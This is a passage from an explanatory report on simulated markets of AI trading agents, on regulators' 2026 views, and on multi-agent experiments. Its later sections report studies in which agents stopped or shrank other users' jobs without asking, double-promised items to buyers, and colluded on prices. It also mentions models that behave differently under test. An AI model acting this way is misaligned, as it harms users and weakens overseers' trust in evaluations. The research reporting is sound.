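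The conclusion depends on how the model separates views from risk rules. Advisers from every provider use the same kinds of risk rules, so changing the provider can't change when a client sells. If a language model decided for itself when to reduce risk, clients of one provider might all sell at once, and concentration would matter more. The model also has no independent investors who could buy during a sell-off or sell ahead of the advisers. Kohli notes that such investors could make the falls smaller or larger.

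### What each remedy interrupts

A trading halt gives buyers time to arrive. A five-second halt was enough in the futures market in 2010, where the selling was temporary and the price had fallen faster than buyers could respond. But a halt doesn't remove the reason for selling. The fund in the first example still has to repay 20 when trading resumes, unless it has found 4 of new money. A halt triggered by a market index would not have occurred on August 7 and 8, 2007, when the quantitative funds were losing heavily and the index hardly moved.

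Rules that force traders to sell at different points can leave some traders who don't have to sell. If the second fund in the example had 30 of its own capital instead of 24, the first fund's selling would never push the second to its limit, and the price would fall by 7.7% instead of almost 10%. Small differences are not enough, since the fund with 24 avoided the first round of selling but had to sell in the next.

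Which kind of staggering works depends on the rule that triggers the selling. When all of Kohli's advisers sold in response to volatility, giving clients different settings reduced the tail loss by 65%, while slower selling reduced it by only 19%. When they all sold after a set loss, slower selling reduced it by 34%, and different settings had no clear effect. Clients already reach a given loss at different times, because some hold more shares than others. A fund with a margin loan can hardly sell more slowly, since such loans often run for only a day.

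Lower leverage limits reduce how much a fund has to sell after a loss. After a 5% fall, a fund holding 100 in assets has to sell 5 if its limit is 2, compared with 20 if its limit is 5. The limit has to apply to all funds, because any fund with a higher limit earns more in good times. It should not tighten automatically when prices become volatile.

In Aldridge's model, a fee on all traders can discourage trend followers, but it doesn't encourage anyone to trade against the trend. Paying market makers more does encourage this, and it lets them withstand more trend-following capital before they leave.

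### When diverse models help

Diverse models protect a market from errors that the models don't share. In one of Kohli's tests, advisers received a falsely pessimistic view of the market for five days. When only the largest provider's advisers, 80% of the total, received it, prices fell by up to 1.05%. When only the advisers of one of ten equal providers received it, prices fell by 0.19%. But when all advisers received it, prices fell about as much with ten equal providers as with one dominant provider.

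Tailoring advice more closely to each client also reduces crowding into the same shares. Among advisers with strong views, giving more weight to each client's circumstances reduced unusual price differences between shares by 15%, but market-wide selling became somewhat worse.

The funds of August 2007 show why separate models may not be enough. Different firms had built the models, but they had arrived at similar portfolios and used similar limits. When the funds had to sell, there was no large group of investors without debt who could buy. A market needs variety in what traders can do in a crisis as much as in how they form their opinions. Saxena and colleagues found that mixing models can also make a market less predictable.

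Differences of opinion among advisers can slightly deepen a crash. When Kohli's advisers had strong views, the tail loss was 2.05% if those views were independent and 1.44% if all advisers used the same provider. Advisers who agree crowd into the same favorites, and their purchases absorb some of the forced sales. This result depends on the assumption that each further order moves the price less than the one before. When Kohli made price moves proportional to orders, the effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

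## How far the simulations predict real markets with AI traders

Kohli's estimates of how far AI advisers would push prices down depend on assumptions about how the advisers trade and how strongly their orders move prices. Every other simulation relies on similar assumptions. Modelers have little evidence from markets with AI traders to check these against, because few firms let AI agents trade on their own.

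### How modelers check an artificial market

Researchers usually start by checking whether simulated prices show the stylized facts of real prices. This check rules out some models, but very different models pass it, including Cont and Bouchaud's market of linked traders and the market with strong price impact in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*.

The two models imply different remedies for extreme price moves. In Cont and Bouchaud's market, fewer links between traders would remove nearly all of them, while in the other model the remedy would be a market that absorbs orders better. A regulator who knew only that both models matched the data could not choose between the remedies.

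A stronger test starts with calibration, or choosing a model's settings so that its output matches real data. The modeler might measure how often orders arrive, how large they are and how far the price moves after each one, then run the simulation with thousands of combinations of settings and keep the closest match. Order data narrow the choice of settings more than prices do, because they show how strongly real prices respond to an order. According to *TraderTalk* (2024), which tests whether a language model can imitate two people negotiating a trade, researchers have not agreed on a method for calibrating agent-based models.

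A model with enough settings can match almost any record, so the modeler should test it by forecasting data not used to calibrate it. Scholl and colleagues did not do this when they predicted volatility from the funds' wealth. Bao and colleagues' switching model passed such a test in all seven of their markets, but the test involved people in a laboratory and forecasts one period ahead.

Such forecasts are harder to set up when the traders are language models, because their training texts may already contain the outcomes. Ren and colleagues describe several attempts to measure this leakage. In *The Memorization Problem*, models recalled exact index levels and returns from before their training data ended, but none from after. Telling them to ignore this knowledge did not help, and they could work out hidden company names and dates from small clues.

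*Profit Mirage* compared trading agents' Sharpe ratios before and after that cutoff. The Sharpe ratio is an investment's return above the safe interest rate, divided by its volatility. The ratios fell by 51% to 62%, so an agent with a ratio of 2 before the cutoff would have one between 0.76 and 0.98 after it.

Some of the skill is real, however. ChronoGPT-Instruct has a separate version for each year, trained only on text published by then. Its Sharpe ratio was 0.95, compared with 1.53 and 1.76 for two unrestricted models, which implies at least 54% to 62% of their apparent forecasting ability was genuine.

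These studies tested agents on recorded prices that the agents could not change, but the problem also affects artificial markets. A simulated index can follow the real one simply because the traders' training data covered that period. A close match is good evidence for the simulation only if the simulated months came after the training data ended.

Researchers can also compare simulated traders with people in the same experiment, as Saxena and colleagues did. This is the right test for a simulation of human investors. But predicting a market of AI traders requires simulated traders that resemble the agents firms use, and the model that behaves most like people may be the wrong choice.

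Language models have an advantage here over older artificial traders, since the experimenter can test the same model that a firm uses. But the firm's agent also has its own instructions, data, memory and tools. GPT-4o behaved very differently in two nearly identical auctions, so a result for the model alone may not carry over to a firm's agent.

### What the simulations leave out

In the share market of Hommes and colleagues, savings earn 5% per period, but a period has no fixed real-world length. The bubble with a γ of 1.3 turned around by itself only because the interest rate pulls the price back toward 60. If a period is one trading day and savings earn 5% a year, that pull is about 250 times weaker. Under the same rule, the price then keeps rising until something outside the formula stops it, such as traders running out of money. With this rule, a bubble ends by itself only if savings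 earn more than about 1.7% per period. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to the height or length of a real bubble, even if real traders forecast exactly as the participants did.

Most of the simulated markets with language-model traders have between 6 and 20 traders. The number of traders matters a great deal in Kirman's model of imitation, but it matters less if the traders share a language model and so act like a few independent traders.

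The traders in most of these experiments can buy only one asset. Real investors can sell an overpriced share and buy a similar, cheaper one, which should help prices return to fundamental value. But when investors own many assets, losses in one can spread to others, as happened among quantitative funds in August 2007.

Firms also limit what their trading programs may do. Ren and colleagues note that European rules require investment firms to test trading algorithms before using them, check orders before they reach the market and monitor trading in real time. A cap on the size of a holding would keep an agent from continuing to buy as a bubble grows. But if many firms have similar limits, they can be forced to sell at the same time. Adding risk limits to a simulation could therefore make its market more stable or less stable.

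None of the language-model markets includes a person who can overrule a trader. Someone watching the market could stop a bubble that takes weeks to build, but would struggle to respond to a crash like the one in May 2010, which took minutes.

Lopez Lira has built one of the more detailed simulations. Its order book carries unfilled orders over to the next round and can fill an order in part, and its traders differ in strategy, information and starting wealth. These features make the simulation more realistic, but each one adds settings that the modeler has to choose, which creates more ways to match the data by accident.

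The models also go out of date. Even successive versions of one model, such as Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3, can behave very differently. Firms that rent a model face this problem too, because AI companies update these models and the version now trading may not be the one the firm tested.

### How much AI agents trade in 2026

Programs have traded for decades without human approval of each order, and they were active in the crises of 2007 and 2010. Ren and colleagues explain that the rules for supervising such programs assume that the program's logic is written down, that the firm's accounts show everything the program is tracking, and that a tested version keeps responding the same way to the same inputs. Language-model agents violate all three assumptions because they explain themselves in free text that may misstate their reasons, their stored memories influence later orders, and they can respond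 differently to identical inputs. The 2007 and 2010 crises are thus good evidence about borrowing and speed, but not about how language models trade.

The best figures on current use come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, a UK regulator. *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that 86% of firms use AI, up from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022 (Bank of England, 2024). These figures include older machine learning, so they are weak evidence of how many firms use AI agents.

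Firms in the survey also reported how much authority they give AI agents. The table shows their answers, as reported in Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

| What the firm's agents may do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people control | 80% |
| Act within defined restrictions | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Act with broad autonomy | 2% |

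The shares add up to more than 100% because a firm can have several kinds of agent. They cover all uses, including customer service and paperwork, so 46% is not the share of firms whose agents trade. According to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* article, fewer than a tenth of the firms expected agents to execute trades within the next year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI make trading decisions on its own. Only about 100 firms completed the full questionnaire, so the 2% with broadly autonomous agents are about two firms. All answers were self-reported.

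A global survey had similar results. *An eye on AI in financial services*, a summary of the survey by the law firm Burges Salmon, reports that over half of financial firms were experimenting with agents and about 21% had moved beyond pilot projects. Burges Salmon thinks these are mostly financial technology companies.

The British survey covers regulated firms, so it misses individuals who let an agent manage their savings. It also doesn't measure how often people simply accept what an agent recommends. If a thousand fund managers approve the same model's suggestion, their orders are as correlated as if the model had placed them. Four in five firms already use agents to support decisions, so correlated trading could arise well before autonomous trading becomes common.

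The same survey points to a weakness that the artificial markets don't include, which is firms' shared dependence on outside suppliers. These suppliers provide 53% of the AI systems that firms consider most important, and three companies account for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. Only 24% of firms said they understood these outside systems in depth. A faulty update at one supplier could make many firms miscalculate their risks at once, even if their traders normally make different decisions.

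### What the authorities have concluded

In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time. According to Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*, he named herding as a possible future risk. He said the Bank's job was to watch whether AI use grew as expected and whether the Bank had missed anything.

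The parliamentary committee later accused the Bank of a "wait and see" approach and called for stress tests designed for AI. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the accusation in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), a letter dated April 1. Breeden wrote that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in ways that would pose systemic risk, but that the risk could grow rapidly. Breeden also disclosed that the Bank was working with foreign counterparts to simulate when AI traders would herd. This work might examine whether agents' goals should include public policy aims, an idea close to Ouyang and Sui's stabilizing instructions and open to the same objection.

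Bruce (2026), in *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, reports that Meg Hillier, the parliamentary committee's chair, criticized the finance ministry for not using its powers to regulate the main AI and cloud suppliers. A minister expected the first decisions by the end of the year.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, is running *Project Logos* (2026) with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The project, made public in June, will put fund managers that follow fixed rules and others run by language models into the same simulated market and compare how they invest. Its outline also lists tests of whether the agents amplify stress and which interventions change their behavior.

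Central banks have experience with such methods. *Agent-based modeling at central banks*, a review by economists at several of them, covers models of households, financial institutions and central bank policy. Project Logos can show which features of an agent lead to herding, but it can't show how many real firms use agents with those features, so the Bank will still need surveys or trading records.

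At the end of June, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) went further than the April letter. Breeden told a conference of central bankers that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that "our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents." Breeden thought it unrealistic for a person to approve everything an agent does, and raised the possibility of market-wide guardrails similar to trading halts. Breeden also mentioned evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use. This problem applies to Project Logos too, because its simulated market is a test.

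Outdated rules are a problem in the United States too. Ren and colleagues report that American bank regulators replaced their main guidance on model risk in April 2026, and that the new version excludes generative and agentic AI. According to the FCA's *The Mills Review*, risks shift from harm within one firm to harm across the system as firms and customers hand over more decisions to AI, but this is no reason to rush into writing new rules.

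In November 2026, Hall gave a longer list of dangers, saying that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Two weeks later, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) cited recent incidents as evidence that agents are hard to control, both singly and in groups. Yet the Financial Policy Committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited, according to Business Quarter. The committee asked for safeguards to grow with the agents' authority, and warned that agents could cause trouble collectively even if each worked as intended.

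Between October 2025 and November 2026, officials changed their view of what could happen much more than their view of the present. Their warnings do not independently confirm the simulations, because the Bank is relying on a simulation to learn when agents herd.

For now, the Bank is more worried about other dangers. Breeden called cyberattacks using AI the most immediate concern for financial stability. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) includes a special feature on AI in finance, and its foreword points to cyber threats and dependence on a few suppliers.

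The recent market trouble described in the Bank's report came from hedge funds that have borrowed heavily to follow similar strategies in several countries' government bonds. Their forced selling contributed to a rise in French bond yields, but the trouble spread little to other markets. The same kind of selling occurs in the leverage simulations, and it did not require language models here.

### Why many traders doubt that agents will replace them soon

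Professional traders interviewed for *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) expect to keep their jobs for some time, citing the risk of an agent going rogue and the value of human relationships.

Traders stand to gain from this conclusion, but the large firms that forbid AI to decide on trades seem to share at least the caution. A bank that lets an agent trade bears the losses from its mistakes and can't easily explain the agent's decisions to a regulator. The argument about relationships is much stronger for a large bond trade that a buyer negotiates with a dealer than for shares on an electronic exchange, where programs match orders without either side knowing the other.

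The traders could be right about when firms will hand over control, and the simulations could still be right about what would happen afterwards. The traders' doubts make it less urgent to know whether a market full of autonomous agents would form bubbles, but they don't apply to human traders who all follow advice from similar models.

### Predictions that data could test now

If language models trade as much alike as Ross and colleagues measured, firms that use them should buy and sell together more than other firms do. This would be hard to detect from prices, because it would take about 76 years of daily prices to notice the 0.2 percentage point rise in volatility that Kohli's AI advisers caused, even if returns followed a bell curve and nothing else changed.

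A regulator can learn much more from orders. If 1,000 traders place orders with an average correlation of only 0.01, the earlier formula shows that the variance of their average order is 11 times what it would be if they were independent. An estimate of this variance from 50 trading days is typically off by about 20%, so a regulator who could see all the orders would detect the correlation within a few months, even though no pair of traders would look suspicious.

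The regulator would then need to find out whether a shared model caused the similar trading, because people who read the same news also trade alike. It could look at what happens when an AI company replaces its model on a known date. If the company's customers all change their orders that day and other traders don't, the shared model is the likely reason.

This test requires a record of which version of which model suggested or placed each order. Ren and colleagues found no study that records everything needed to reconstruct even one agent's decision, and they consider examining many agents at once an open problem. Firms could keep such records now, before agents trade large sums.

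Some agents already trade real or pretend money in public contests. Researchers could use their orders to test whether the correlation between models from different companies is still near 0.5 outside the scenarios that Ross and colleagues wrote. Contests can't show whether agents cause bubbles unless the agents trade enough to move prices.

Aldridge's prediction that trend-riding agents lengthen runs of falling prices can be tested with price data alone. The first test, on cryptocurrencies, did not directly support it. A better test would compare the same market before and after agents became common in it, which requires knowing when that happened.

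Collusion through punishment also leaves traces in orders, because the algorithms trade more aggressively after an unexplained price jump. Real markets have such jumps, for example when index funds have to buy a share that has joined an index. Honest traders would also react, because they could profit if the price returned to its earlier level. A regulator would therefore have to check whether the algorithms also traded more aggressively on later, unrelated news. That requires records that identify the traders, like those Kirilenko and colleagues had for the 2010 crash.

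Predictions about bubbles and crashes caused by AI agents can't yet be tested against real data, because they concern markets where such agents control a large share of the money. Regulators could improve the simulations in the meantime. Breeden notes that the Bank already runs stress exercises in which firms respond to one another's actions over several rounds. If firms entered the agents they plan to use, with their real instructions and risk limits, modelers would no longer have to guess how those agents are set up.

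## Do the findings hold for AI agents that do not trade?

Many more AI agents write software, book appointments or shop for people than trade shares. A finding from an artificial market applies to these agents only if whatever caused it in the market is also present in their situation. Four conditions account for most of the results so far.

| Condition | What it produced in artificial markets | Other agents that meet it |
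|---|---|---|
| Payoffs depend on what the others do | Bubbles where acting alike pays, shrinking profits where it doesn't | Agents that share a budget, a calendar or a vocabulary |
| Everyone reacts to the same signal | Simultaneous buying or selling | Agents that read the same status page |
| Agents learn from one another's results | Switching to whatever worked last | Agents that see whose requests succeeded |
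| Agents run on common models | Correlated trading | Any group of copies |

Debt-driven crashes also need a lender or a rule that forces traders to sell, and the experiments below contain nothing like it.

Behavior also depends on whether agents gain or lose by choosing what others choose. Agents that share a server or a budget lose by it, like the producers in the crop market of Heemeijer and colleagues, so their choices should overshoot and swing back rather than form bubbles. Agents that have to agree on something gain by it, like the share traders.

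### Crowding onto one server

In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 agents one computing job each and a choice between two simulated servers. Server A could finish six jobs per round and server B two, so together they could finish all 16 in two rounds. In all 12 groups of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna that saw how many requests each server had just received, all 16 agents chose A, the ten that A turned away moved to B, and the eight still waiting went back to A. These groups needed four rounds. Groups that couldn't see the counts finished sooner because most rejected agents tried A again.

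In the main experiment, server A broke down and recovered, but the status report ran two rounds late and still listed it as down. With nine agents left and one round to go, the researchers showed every agent a record of a job that had just succeeded at A. A had room for six more jobs and B for two, so eight of the nine could still finish. Four of the five models sent all or nearly all their requests to A and finished about six jobs. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite leaned toward B, the smaller server, and finished 4.9 on average. An agent that expected the other eight to choose A would have had a two-in-three chance of a place there and a certain place at B.

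Hiding other agents' results does not solve the problem. In another version, Claude Haiku 5.5 agents missed 74% of their deadlines when they couldn't see the request counts and 20% when they could, because the counts let them learn from one agent's success that A was working again.

The researchers then gave each agent a number between 0 and 1 without saying what it was for. Groups of nine GPT-6.1 Sol agents finished 5.1 jobs on average when all nine had the same number and 7.25 when each had its own. The agents chose A about equally often in both cases (160 and 158 times out of 216), so the gain came from members of the same group choosing differently. Gemini improved too, but the numbers had no effect on Claude Haiku 5.5 and almost none on GPT-6 Luna. Visitors to the El Farol bar likewise needed different forecasting rules so that they would not all make the same choice.

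Crowding did no harm when only six jobs were left or when the agents had a second round, so it is mainly a problem when both capacity and time are short.

### One agent each, or one agent for everyone

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that serve different people. They compared a single agent that served all users with teams in which each user had an agent and the agents could message one another. The 77 scenarios covered four settings:

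- Researchers share an overnight budget of tokens, the units of text that AI companies bill for.
- Programmers share test machines before a software release.
- Urgent patients need appointments at a fully booked clinic.
- Friends place a group order or book a trip through personal assistants.

The table gives the results for two Claude models. The first two rows show the value of the completed work as a share of the maximum possible. The clinic row shows how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who gave up the slot got a new one.

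| Setting | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the fourth setting, one user had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The single agent honored it about twice as often as the teams. In at least 94% of team runs, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had it in view in only 47–67% of them. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of the failed Opus 5 runs, while simply rerunning them fixed 46%.

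Crowding explains only part of these losses. As the number of users sharing a token budget rose from four to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. This passivity would rarely show up in artificial markets, because the program running the market usually gives each trader a turn.

Agents running on GPT and Qwen models often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking, on average 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Runs where this happened usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario where it didn't. A test that measured only the group's total would therefore reward behavior that the owners of those jobs would probably not want.

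### Conventions and copies

Researchers use the naming game to study how groups settle on a convention. Two randomly chosen agents each pick a word. In the version that *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes, a match earns 100 points, a mismatch loses 50, and agents remember their last five meetings. The rules don't reward agreement across the whole group, yet groups of language models reliably settle on one word.

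Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) found in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* that a group may settle on a different word from the one a single agent prefers. A single Llama 3.1 agent prefers "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more copies lean toward "gay". Four models had nearly the same individual preference between "her" and "his", but groups of agents settled on "her" for two of the models and on "his" for the other two. The outcome also depended on group size, with GPT-4o groups choosing "African" over "White" in 63% of runs at the smallest size shown and in all runs at the largest. To simulate large groups, the researchers replaced the models with programs that picked words at random using the models' own probabilities.

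Agreement among copies of a model doesn't prove that they influence one another. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested small open models and found that copies agreed largely because they already favored the same names from a list. When each agent saw the list in its own random order, copies of seven of the eight models still agreed but took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long, and copies of the eighth no longer agreed reliably. Shared preferences had produced something like correlated trading with the original list, and agreement depended more on interaction once the lists were shuffled.

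Copies also act alike when nothing rewards them for doing so. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 18 of 30 agents building a game gave their branch of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents that shared a job queue wrote programs that contacted it 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs.

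### Buying and selling for people

Markets for goods and services most closely resemble the artificial markets. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude agents sell their belongings and buy those of colleagues. In the run that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

In two parallel runs, each person's agent ran on either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Haiku 4.5, chosen at random. Opus sellers got $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. Part of that gap probably comes from differences in the goods sold, because Opus buyers paid only $2.45 less than Haiku buyers for the same item. A market of identical agents would not have revealed the disadvantage of having a Haiku agent. The participants didn't notice it either, and rated deals by the two models as equally fair.

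*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a second-hand market of 100 agents and then let a different model control 20 of them. All five models tested tried to promise the same item to several buyers, even with ordinary instructions. Each promise can look reasonable by itself, but accepting an offer doesn't reserve the item. Sales targets and deadlines raised the number of such attempts from 71 to 107.

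Whether targets and deadlines harmed buyers depended on the model the surrounding agents ran on. When the other 80 agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro or GPT-5.4-mini, targets and deadlines increased the share of bad purchases by the tested agents by about ten percentage points. These were items that the seller had misdescribed, never owned or also promised to someone else. The share did not rise when the other agents ran on GPT-5.5.

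A habit that all buyers share can also change what sellers compete on. In Bansal, Hua and colleagues' *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), agents ordering meals and home repairs from businesses' agents favored the first offer so strongly that responding faster gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that quality did. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may favor the first offer less.

### Teams that share a goal

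A company's own team of agents has no rival interests, which removes much of what causes trouble in a market. Even so, Shen, Zhu and colleagues found in *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) that such teams were better than single agents at achieving business goals but behaved less safely.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the reason. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which of 100 intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both. Of the 100 patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 at $4,000 each. Discharging the other 73 cost $500 each, which brought the average to at least $1,445.

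The researchers compared one agent with a team of a manager and eight programmers, all copies of the same Claude model. The team's program caught a much smaller share of the cases than the single agent's with Mythos Preview (59 percentage points less), Opus 4.7 (36) and Opus 4.6 (35), but hardly less with two other models. In a second task, building a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and 12 to 17 points for the others.

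Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to others when many could act. Agents in teams kept to their own module. They were less likely to run the finished program on real data, notice the missed patients or try to fix the problem. Accounting for these three behaviors shrank the average gap from 24 points to 4. In the news task, the same behaviors consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

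Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system and have the manager write down the safety requirements. Experiments with artificial markets could not have predicted this failure, because traders have no shared task to neglect.

### Where the comparison with markets fails

Agents outside markets can usually talk to one another. Talking helped with the token budget, where Opus 5 teams reached 30% of the best possible value when they could exchange messages and only 7% when they couldn't. In the clinic, however, teams that couldn't exchange messages did at least as well as those that could with four of the five models, perhaps because they could read shared notes on patients. Talking can also benefit the agents at other people's expense. In one of Anthropic's pricing games, sellers with a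 private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round, although sellers without one also colluded tacitly.

A single owner of a group of agents can reorganize all of it, which nobody can do with rival trading firms. When Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent and told it to rank jobs by value, Claude teams of four and eight outperformed the single agent that served everyone. Clearer booking instructions raised Opus 5 teams at the clinic from 70.5% to 95.3%. But agents that meet in a shared workspace may have no common owner to appoint a lead or give such instructions.

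Most groups of agents outside markets also lack a price. Traders can learn something from a price about how much others want an asset, and a price also makes the highest bidders the most likely buyers. The programmers' agents had no price to guide them, and they completed only 19–49% of pairs of fixes in order of importance, compared with 97–100% for the single agent. When the researchers gave Opus 5 agents the release manager's ranking, the team reached about 97% of the best possible value without a lead.

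Outside markets, researchers also have no fundamental value for measuring how far a group has strayed. Paliskara and colleagues instead calculated the best possible plan for some settings. Srinivasan and colleagues used the lone agent's choice as the target, which assumes that the agent weighed patients' lives against cost correctly.

### What a test of one agent misses

Testing one agent can't show how a team of agents running the same model will behave, and the sepsis and news tasks show that a team's behavior on one task is a poor guide to its behavior on another. Testing a group of copies is better, but it can make a model look more or less stable than it would be in a mixed group. For example, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash looked stable among their own copies but joined bubbles in mixed markets.

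We can estimate the opposite error from the server experiment. Suppose seven of the nine remaining agents run on Claude Haiku 5.5, which always chose A, and two on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which chose B 68% of the time. The agents can't see each other's choices, so mixing the models should not change how each one chooses. A would be full, B would receive 1.4 jobs on average, and the group would finish about 7.4 jobs, compared with 6.0 for nine copies of Haiku and 4.9 for nine copies of Gemini.

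Evaluators can't test every mixture of models. Five models can fill a team of eight in 495 ways, and running 74 of Paliskara and colleagues' scenarios once with Opus 5 teams takes about 3.4 billion tokens. Evaluators can instead place the tested model in a few likely surroundings, as Wang and colleagues did, and assign models to users at random, as in Project Deal.

The size of the group also needs to vary, since Llama's preference reversed only in groups of six or more. The agents' instructions and histories need to vary too, because copies with identical prompts probably exaggerate the crowding. Anthropic expects agents in real use to behave less alike than its test agents did, since they will start from different information.
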